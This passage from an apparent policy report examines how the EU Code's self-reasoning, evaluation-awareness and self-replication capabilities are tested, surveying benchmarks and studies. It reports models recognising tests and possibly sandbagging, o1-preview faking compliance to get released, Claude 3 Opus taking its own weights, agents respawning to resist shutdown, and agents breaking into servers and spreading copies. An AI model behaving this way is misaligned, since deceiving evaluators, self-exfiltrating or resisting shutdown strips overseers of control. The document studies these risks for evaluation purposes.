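They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's open-weight Gemma 2, giving each model ten attempts at each task. The highest overall scores came from commercial models, though Gemma 2 came close on several tasks. Scores fell as the hints became less helpful, and no model passed the hardest versions even on its best attempt. A carefully written prompt improved performance by 5% to 20%, depending on the task, so a provider that skipped this step would have underestimated its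 model.

The leading models completed the base tasks most of the time and the explicit tasks about half the time. Fronsdal and Lindner conclude that the low scores on the full tests came from a lack of self-reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because the agents often failed even when they knew exactly what to do. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of base tasks, 50% of explicit tasks and 5% of full tasks. The drop from 50% to 5% is probably because the agent didn't notice the solution, but the equally large drop from 95% to 50% is because it had trouble carrying the solution out.

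In the social tasks, some commercial models refused on ethical grounds to give unfair reviews, so Fronsdal and Lindner added a version in which players rate each other's jokes. A refusal shows what a model tends to do, which the Code treats as a propensity, but the model may still understand how to get its paper accepted.

None of these tests measures whether a model recognises when it is being evaluated, which is a more basic gap for a provider working under the Code. The self-modification tasks also fit item 10 at least as well as item 8. Coding agents now routinely repair broken scripts, so passing the script-repair task might show little more than debugging skill.

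### Newer agents

The six models are about two years old or more, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) uses different tests on newer models and scores what an agent knows separately from how it acts. The table shows some of its results on agents' internal functions, for tasks that need one step of reasoning ("single-hop") and several ("multi-hop").

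| Model | Single-hop: knowing | Single-hop: acting | Multi-hop: knowing | Multi-hop: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 58% | 38% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 40% | 8% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 94% | 4% | 17% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually had the right knowledge on the single-hop tasks but almost never acted correctly. A provider that only asked its model questions could greatly overestimate how well the model uses what it knows as an agent. Gemini 3 Pro often acted correctly on the multi-hop tasks despite a very low score for knowledge, so a test that measures only actions can overstate an agent's self-knowledge.

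GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 in every column, so a provider can't assume that this kind of self-reasoning improves with each release.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers have more, and more recent, evidence on models' ability to recognise tests, which they call evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or real use.

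In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

They then calculated each model's AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

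The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. OpenAI's results, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so 0.89 is unlikely to be the current maximum.

A set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. All the models also tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. If a study takes most of its "real" conversations from one company's model, it may partly measure whether other models recognise that company's style.

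Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests without prompting, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. But this assumes that the model doesn't deliberately give wrong answers to hide its ability, and neither this study nor earlier ones checked for that. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise tests, and a low score is weaker evidence that it can't.

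### How often models mention a test unprompted

Testers can also count how often a model remarks on the test by itself, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Published figures vary widely:

- Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, according to Li and colleagues.
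- Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange, as Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports.
- Anthropic's own report on Sonnet 4.5 describes a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training, again according to Li and colleagues.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos*, gives a figure of 29%.

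The figures for Sonnet 4.5 presumably differ so much because they come from different tests. So a provider that reports a rate without describing the scenarios and its counting method tells the AI Office very little. For the same reason, the lower figure for Mythos Preview is not evidence that Anthropic's newer model recognises fewer tests.

All such rates are also minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a chain of thought mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour does not clearly show that they are unaware of being evaluated.

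OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how this limits safety testing. Transformer reports that the model mentioned evaluations in its chain of thought much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo, which had early access to the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

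### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can record its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They can then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the text is a test, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied this method to six models, and in each one the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also respond to a superficial difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or format.

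Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. In several studies cited by Li and colleagues, including work by Anthropic, strengthening or removing these signals changed the models' behaviour on safety tests.

### Why recognising tests affects the other capabilities

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. For most capabilities on the Code's list, the concern is that the model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model hides its ability to plan, a provider will underestimate its planning but may still measure its cyber skills correctly. But if the model can recognise tests in general, every low score becomes less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

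Apollo's experiments with o1-preview give an example of such a change in behaviour. Apollo strongly urged the model to pursue a goal, then let it discover a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version, the model found evidence that its developers would release it only if it complied with their goals. In an otherwise identical version, it found evidence that it was already in use with little oversight. In some runs, the model followed the developers' goals during testing and wrote that it was doing so to get released and pursue its own goal later.

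The scenario shows that a model could combine all three abilities: it identified its goal and its stage of development, then used both facts to choose a strategy. The scenario was artificial and pushed the model strongly towards one goal, so the result doesn't indicate how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Recognising a test can also make a model look riskier than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also cheat on an ability test by exploiting the fact that there is a hidden answer to find. So a provider can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that the true risk is higher than the measured risk.

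The replication test by Aldermoor, the fictional company, shows how large the effect could be. Its model copied itself in 3 of 100 runs, which put the true success rate below about 8%, under the 10% threshold for Tier 2. Suppose Aldermoor reads the transcripts and finds that the model mentioned being in a test in 60 runs, and that all three successes came from the other 40. If the model was holding back in the 60 runs, only the 40 are informative. The success rate in those 40 is 7.5%, and the same statistical method gives an upper limit of about 18%.

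Aldermoor could no longer argue that its model was clearly below Tier 2. Even the 18% figure could be too low, because the model may have recognised some of the 40 tests without saying so. It could also be too high, if the model mentioned tests mainly in runs where it was already performing poorly. The company can't tell which from the transcripts alone.

### What the Code requires testers to do about it

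Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to minimise the risk of deception, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of test recognition or require providers to measure it separately.

It is not always clear whether a change in behaviour counts as deception. A model might be more cautious in tests because the scenarios seem contrived, without aiming to mislead anyone. The glossary's definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. That could include this model's caution, but the glossary's example is a model trying to evade oversight.

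The provider would have to deal with the problem either way, because the Code also requires external validity (results that hold outside the test). The glossary suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from real conditions. A test that the model easily recognises has poor external validity even if the model does not intend to deceive.

The Code's examples of techniques include giving the model more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' published practices with Appendix 3.2, lists flexible limits on how long a model can work in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Flexible limits and repeated attempts help a model that is trying to succeed, but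 they would do little to reveal the abilities of one that deliberately failed every time. Fine-tuning could be more useful, since training a model to succeed at a task may bring out an ability it was withholding.

Another option is to make tests more realistic. According to Fortune, Anthropic said it still considered Sonnet 4.5 safe despite the model's remarks, but saw them as an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. This may get harder, because newer models tend to be better at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues suggest that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside its results, and they have published software for measuring this.

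Aldermoor could check more directly by suppressing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, repeating its replication test and seeing whether the success rate rises. Appendix 3.4, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, says evaluation teams and independent external evaluators should have access to activations and chains of thought "as appropriate". Without access to activations, evaluators can rely only on the model's answers, writing and behaviour, all of which the model could alter if it recognised the test.

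## What counts as self-replication?

Item 10 of the Code covers a model's capability to "self-replicate", but does not specify what the model must copy, where the copy must run or how long it must last. Researchers use the word for at least four different things, which the agent from the fictional company Aldermoor can illustrate.

| Meaning | What the agent would have to do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
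| Copying | Start a second working copy from files it can already open | Missing software, too little memory |
| Exfiltration | Take its own weights out of secure storage | The company's security |
| Acquiring resources | Get money and computers to run copies | Identity checks, payments, the machines' owners |
| Persistence | Keep copies running while people try to shut them down | Security staff, cloud companies |

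A model can do some of these without the others. If anyone can download its weights, it can be copied without exfiltration. An agent might also copy itself to another server but fail to persist there because staff find and delete the copy. Recital 110 of the AI Act seems to cover only copying, while ARC Evals' definition also included acquiring resources. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, defines separate levels for replication and persistence.

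The definition of a copy also matters. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai use a fairly strict one (Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The copy must be running, have the same functions as the original and keep working if the original stops. A backup of the weights on a disk would not count, nor would ten extra chat sessions on Aldermoor's servers, which would all end when the company switched off the model behind them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly requires a complete replica, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them.

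### The Fudan experiments

The Fudan group tested 32 models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI. They ran each model in the same agent software and told it to replicate itself on a second virtual machine. The model's weights and code were in a folder it could read, and the instructions included credentials for the second machine. But the researchers did not explain how to make the copy, and they left some necessary software off the list of requirements so that the agent would have to notice what was missing.

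Each system had ten attempts, with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on its size. An attempt succeeded only if the copy was running on the second machine and replied to a greeting from a tester.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, based on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven attempts out of ten, and a model small enough for a mid-range personal computer succeeded in three. Systems with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69). Failing all ten attempts doesn't prove that a system can't succeed, because a system with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about 5% of the time.

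Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with downloadable weights, because a copy that relied on a company's servers would stop working if the company turned them off. Nobody was guarding the weight files, so the main experiment tested copying but not exfiltration.

Pan and colleagues also tested one of the models in harder scenarios. In a single run, they told it to stop anyone from killing its process. It arranged for a new instance to start whenever the old one ended, and this worked when the researchers tried to shut it down. In another scenario, the model read that a newer version would replace it and copied itself to another server. They describe this as self-exfiltration "without explicit instructions", but they had asked the model to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade, which comes close to asking for a copy.

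The group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), includes a similar case in which a person had set up the system to copy itself when a shutdown began. The copy survived after the original stopped. These results are weak evidence of persistence, because nobody then tried to find and remove the copies.

### RepliBench and the UK trend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the RepliBench benchmark in 2025. It splits replication into four areas that match the four meanings above: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying a model on a computer, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families.

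This result is weaker evidence of full replication than it sounds, because the score is "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also scores each task separately and does not test whether a model can complete the whole process.

According to Air and colleagues, the Institute later reported that measured self-replication capability had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The increase is clear, but the 60% is not necessarily the chance that a model could replicate in the real world. If the figure comes from component tasks like RepliBench's, the chance that a model could complete all of them in sequence could be much lower. The Institute also reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations.

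### Why the early results seemed to disagree

In early 2025 the evidence on self-replication looked contradictory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded from their own tests that their models posed little risk of it, and the RepliBench results also suggested that models could not yet self-replicate. Yet the Fudan group reported self-replication by models that ranked well below OpenAI's on public leaderboards.

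Pan and colleagues blame poor elicitation in the companies' tests. They may be partly right, since agent software makes a big difference and the companies published few details of theirs.

But the tests also measured different things. The Fudan agents received their files and credentials at the start and had to complete the whole replication process. RepliBench covered many more obstacles but tested each one separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. It describes the two as complementary because one tests depth and the other breadth. Neither showed a model replicating for a sustained period against realistic obstacles.

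The Fudan test was easier in some ways but harder in another, because its agents had to reproduce themselves exactly, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked their models to install a different, smaller model. A model could therefore pass the Fudan test and do badly on RepliBench, or the reverse, without either result being wrong.

### From the parts to the whole

Suppose that, to replicate, an agent must gain access to a computer, transfer its files, install the software, start the model and keep it running for a week. If it has an 80% chance of success at each stage and the stages are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A provider that reported only the average success rate per stage, 80%, would make the agent look far more capable of replication than it is.

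The stages may well not be independent, though, and this could move the true figure in either direction:

- The same weakness might cause every failure. If the agent loses track of its work in one run out of five, and does everything correctly in the other four, its overall chance is 80%.
- The agent might be able to try again. With two independent attempts at each stage, its chance per stage rises to 96% and its overall chance to about 82%.
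- Errors might carry over. Separate tests usually start each stage from a clean state, but in a real run a badly installed program could make every later stage harder.
- A failed attempt might alert a security team, which would then block the rest.

The only reliable way to find out is to test the whole sequence, as Aldermoor did.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published tests in which an agent had to break into a prepared server and set up a working copy of a model there. The table gives results for four of the models they tested, excluding runs in which a model refused the task.

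| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 broke in every time but rarely got the copy to work. Its successor, released about three months later, was no better at breaking in but was five times as likely to finish. Overall success can therefore rise sharply when a model improves at a single weak stage, even if its average score hardly changes.

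### What the 2026 tests add

The Palisade tests go further than the Fudan ones because the agents had to gain access to the target machine themselves. Some copies then attacked more machines. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first machine attacked, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

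The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 arguably doesn't measure self-replication, because the agent installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead of its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its own servers. The result shows that Opus 4.6 can set up a large model on a machine it has broken into, but it does not test whether the model could obtain its own weights.

Refusals lower the measured success rate. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it refused more than half the time, so its success rate across all runs was about 15%. The 33% figure is the better guide to capability, and the refusals are evidence about propensity.

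Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers were easy targets, because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent knew its address. Outside the test, an agent would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, which they think is probably the main bottleneck.

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of an AI "worm", a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security weaknesses. On average over 15 seven-day runs, it gained privileged control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. The longest chain had seven generations of copies.

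Some of these copies would not meet the Fudan group's definition. Machines without a powerful graphics processor could not run the language model, so the copies on them relied on a model elsewhere on the network. Guan and colleagues also built specialised software that gave a fairly small model the technical information it lacked. They argue that earlier studies underestimated small models by testing them without such support, which is a reason to treat low scores from basic agent software with caution.

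The most disputed results came from Anthropic in October. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, wrote that small models might be only months away from being capable enough to replicate across cheap devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They had three main results:

- A model with 9 billion parameters managed to get a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.
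- A model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.
- GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight machines in a simulated network in four out of five trials.

Zhou and Freeman describe the last result as an upper bound because the simulated machines had an open connection that required no login. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers as conceding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

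They forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the same rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

The studies cover the four meanings very unevenly:

| Study | Copying | Exfiltration | Acquiring resources | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Whole process | No, files supplied | No, access supplied | A single run |
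| RepliBench | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Air and colleagues | Whole process, but commercial models copied Qwen | No | Broke into prepared servers | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues | Whole process on suitable machines | No | Broke into prepared machines | No single machine to switch off |
| Zhou and Freeman | A different model | No | Used unlocked devices | Relied on one outside server |

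Only RepliBench deals with secure storage. In 2023, ARC Evals imagined an agent earning money and renting its own computers, but no agent did this in the experiments that ran the process from start to finish. The agents in the 2026 experiments took over other people's machines instead. That may be a more realistic route for a criminal's agent, but providers can learn little from it about whether their models could support themselves legally.

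### Whether models try to replicate

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the agent to replicate itself. Other studies examine whether models replicate without being asked, which is a question about propensity.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which agents had to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Starting more copies is a normal way to do this job, so the researchers also measured whether agents made more copies than they needed. According to Air and colleagues, over half the models tried to replicate under such pressure. Some models obeyed explicit resource limits until they learned that they would be shut down if they failed, while the Claude models remained stable.

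Air and colleagues cite an exfiltration experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model took its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The difference suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the situation, so a test in one setting is a poor predictor of behaviour in others.

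### Does simple copying matter?

Researchers disagree about how much a provider should worry if its model can copy itself but can do nothing else on the list.

Those who consider copying important stress that it makes shutdown harder. In a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, METR writes that misalignment risk "can only scale so far" as long as people can easily catch agents and shut them down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the evolutionary argument that if copies differ slightly, those better at avoiding detection or making money will replace the others, even if nobody designed them to.

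The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Pan and colleagues also quote, would forbid even failed attempts to self-replicate, because they "indicate unacceptable intent". He also thinks such attempts are relatively easy to define and detect. This is true of an agent that secretly copies itself to an outside server, but less convincing for one that starts a second copy because its job is to keep a busy service running.

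Sceptics reply that copying files and starting a program is routine computer administration. Engineers install open-weight models every day, so a model that does the same adds little to the number of copies in the world. Size is another obstacle. In the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and one said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs so much computing power.

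Air and colleagues answer part of the sceptics' case. Large transfers are normal at companies that work with AI, and each copy in their experiments took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. Smaller models are also becoming more capable. But these points apply mostly to models that run on one or two processors, and the sceptics' case is stronger for the largest models.

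Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the software project Rocky Linux, made a broader criticism of Anthropic's experiments, writing that "the experiment was engineered to succeed." He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread and that the target devices needed no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

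The objection about orders does little to weaken a claim about capability, because a criminal could give the same orders. The objection about passwords is stronger, because having the passwords let the agents skip a stage they would usually face in the real world. The Palisade and Toronto experiments included that stage, but only with machines the researchers had made vulnerable.

A model must therefore be capable of simple copying to replicate without help, but this skill is weak evidence that it could escape control. In 2025, the skill still separated stronger models from weaker ones. An agent can now set up a large model on an unfamiliar server in most attempts, so a provider learns more from testing the remaining obstacles, especially secure storage and attempts to remove the copies.

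It should also consider who might remove those obstacles, as the criminals do in Aldermoor's theft scenario.

### Self-improvement and automated AI research

Item 10 groups replication with self-improvement and changes to a model's "implementation environment". The Code's drafters did not explain why, but it may be because each can make a safety assessment out of date without a human decision. A statement by Yoshua Bengio and others, which Pan and colleagues quote, likewise says that no AI should "copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. The statement covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

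One of Anthropic's experiments shows how the three can overlap. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes did not change the models' weights, so on a narrow reading no model improved itself. A provider would still need to know that the later copies, working in a different environment, performed much better.

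Item 11, on automating AI research and development, covers work on any AI system, including one unrelated to the model doing the work. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. This is evidence for item 11 but not for self-replication, and it would be self-improvement only if the work made Claude or its successors more capable.

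Both items are relevant to "recursive self-improvement", which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes as a process in which AI systems build, test and improve themselves. A model that trained a better successor without human help would show the capabilities in item 11 and arguably the self-improvement in item 10, depending on whether a successor counts as the same model. But it might be unable to copy itself to a rented server. If Aldermoor gave the AI Office one combined score for item 10, the AI Office could not tell whether the model could improve itself, copy itself or both.

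## How well do existing tests measure the four capabilities?

Existing tests measure parts of the four capabilities fairly well under laboratory conditions, but there is little evidence that any of these tests predicts what a model would do outside the laboratory. Self-replication tests come closest to measuring the capability they are named after. No widely used test separates planning from the other skills that a long task requires.

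### Three kinds of validity

The validity of a test is how well its results support the conclusions that people draw from them.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a model might score well at telling test questions from real requests only because its training data included the benchmarks the questions came from. The score would then reflect memory more than awareness of being tested, and the model might not recognise a new test.

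A test has content validity if it covers the whole property it is meant to measure. A set of coding tasks can test autonomous coding well, but it leaves out most of the other things a model might do alone, such as running a business.

External validity is whether the results hold outside the test. Palisade's replication experiments used easy targets, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often replication would succeed on a well-guarded company network.

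Researchers often use a fourth kind, criterion validity, which compares a new test with a measure they already trust. A manufacturer can check a new thermometer against an accurate old one, but nobody has an accepted measure of autonomy or self-reasoning to check new tests against.

### A review of 19 studies

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) applies the first three standards to 19 studies and examines eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. "Autonomous replication" corresponds to part of item 10 of the Code, and "situational awareness" to most of item 8. "Agency" covers both autonomy and planning, so planning has no rating of its own.

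The reviewers searched for studies until August 2025 and chose them for their influence, relevance and coverage. They did not try to include every study, and they acknowledge that this method favours striking demonstrations, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

Some studies dealt with several properties, which produced 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three of the reviewers scored each pair for each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. They then gave each pair a label:

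- A pair with any "insufficient" score was "speculative".
- A pair with at least two "reasonable" scores, and none that were "insufficient", was "highly plausible" if the study found the property and "highly implausible" if it did not.
- Any other pair was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

An overall "highly" label required at least one study at that level and no contrary evidence, however weak. If the evidence was weaker but mostly pointed one way, the property got a "weakly" label. If the evidence was evenly split, or every study was speculative, the property was labelled "speculative".

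These labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that models have a property. "Weakly plausible" means there is some evidence for the property, but the evidence has notable flaws. "Speculative" can apply both to a dramatic result from a very artificial test and to a failure to find anything.

The reviewers also estimated how the labels would change if someone applied the same standards more strictly or more leniently.

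| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Label | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
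| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is scored) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

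None of the 25 pairs got a "reasonable" score for external validity. The reviewers summed up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", but they did not calculate an overall score, because nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties combine.

All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and at least two agreed on all but one. They would often have agreed by chance, because 79% of all individual ratings were "proceed with caution". Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24. Another statistic, designed for lopsided ratings like these, was 0.67. The raters had also seen lists of possible problems drawn up by language models, so their judgements were not fully independent.

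### How the labels hold up against later evidence

The reviewers assessed models available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind today's best models. Newer evidence affects the labels for the Code's four capabilities differently.

Two of the three studies of agency came from METR. The reviewers rated the original time-horizon study "proceed with caution" on all three kinds of validity. They rated METR's follow-up on other fields "insufficient" on construct validity, and therefore speculative. Their main concern was that finishing coding tasks without help does not show that a model could do something very different, such as weapons engineering or manipulating people.

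In METR's latest measurements, models complete tasks that take a person about a week, which leaves little doubt that they can do long software tasks alone. The results do much less to address the reviewers' concern, because the longer tasks are still coding tasks. OpenAI's records of the work its staff delegate to agents have better external validity because the jobs are real, but these are also mostly software and AI research.

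For replication, one different score would have changed the overall label. The Fudan University study was "weakly plausible" and RepliBench "weakly implausible", so they cancelled out. But one rater had scored the content validity of both as "insufficient". If a second rater had agreed about RepliBench, its result would have become speculative and the overall label would have been "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the second rater had agreed about the Fudan study instead.

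The first of these changes is easier to defend, because the reviewers' own scoring guide lists a set of separate, uncombined subtasks as an example of insufficient content validity for replication. RepliBench comes close to fitting that description.

The 2026 experiments by Palisade and the Toronto group ran the replication process from start to finish. If the reviewers scored these studies the same way, they would probably have more evidence for replication than against it, and would raise the label to "weakly plausible". They could not easily raise it further, because their rule does not take a study's age into account, so a negative result from early 2025 would still block a "highly plausible" label even if every newer model could replicate.

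Situational awareness is the only property whose label changes direction depending on the scoring. In the strongest study, a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the models tested failed tasks that required situational awareness. It was the only one of the 25 pairs to earn a "highly" label. Two weakly plausible studies supported the opposite conclusion, which kept the overall label at "weakly implausible".

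The disagreement is largely about memorisation. A strict rater would reject a study that did not rule it out, but a lenient one might accept the result if the behaviour seemed too complex to be memorised.

Most later evidence suggests that the label is out of date, at least for recognising tests. Li and colleagues found that models can tell tests from real use much better than chance, and that newer models tend to do so more accurately. Bengio and colleagues had already written in February 2026 that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests".

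But the reviewers' definition of situational awareness also includes drawing conclusions from such knowledge and acting on them. The evidence that agents do this is still mixed, because newer agents often have the right knowledge but don't use it. A provider therefore could not rely on "weakly implausible" as a reason to leave self-reasoning out of its tests.

### What popular benchmarks cover

Companies often publish their models' scores on general benchmarks, which are large sets of standard questions. These contain almost nothing on the four capabilities.

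In August 2025, researchers sorted 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks using a version of the Code's list with 13 capabilities and nine propensities. A question could belong to several categories. Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the full set.

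| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| For comparison: tendency to hallucinate (make things up) | More than 100,000 |

Even the questions that the model found cover little of what the Code describes. Nearly all the planning questions come from two benchmarks of hard questions that require a model to give an answer but not to carry out a plan. All 11 questions on self-reasoning come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They concern whether a model can identify the limits of its own knowledge, not whether it can detect that it is being evaluated.

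On the experts' sample, about 22% of the capability labels that Gemini assigned were wrong, and it missed about 24% of the labels it should have assigned. It also counted thousands of text-only questions as tests of handling images or other media, for example because they described a diagram.

Gemini's accuracy on the rarest categories is unknown. If only about five questions in nearly 195,000 concern autonomy, the experts' sample of 597 probably contained none or almost none, so it could not reliably be used to check whether Gemini spots them. But even if Gemini missed several times as many as it found, the total would still be tiny.

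The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. All six consist of questions and answers, and none is a specialised test such as RepliBench or METR's tasks. The zero for self-replication therefore means only that these general benchmarks do not test for it.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models depends partly on benchmark scores. If a provider compared a new model with an older one using only popular benchmarks, it could miss that the new model was far better at replicating itself.

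The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) presents a literature review in which its Joint Research Centre identified nine problems with benchmarks in general. One is that developers reuse old test data, so a model may have seen the questions during training. Another is that a one-off test is a poor guide to behaviour in a changing environment.

### Combining the tests into one score

Most tests examine one capability at a time, but a model would need several at once to escape human control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, combines 29 tests into a single score for the risk of losing control.

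The tests cover 13 aspects of a model's behaviour, each with a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more risk. The researchers average these into three factors and multiply them:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

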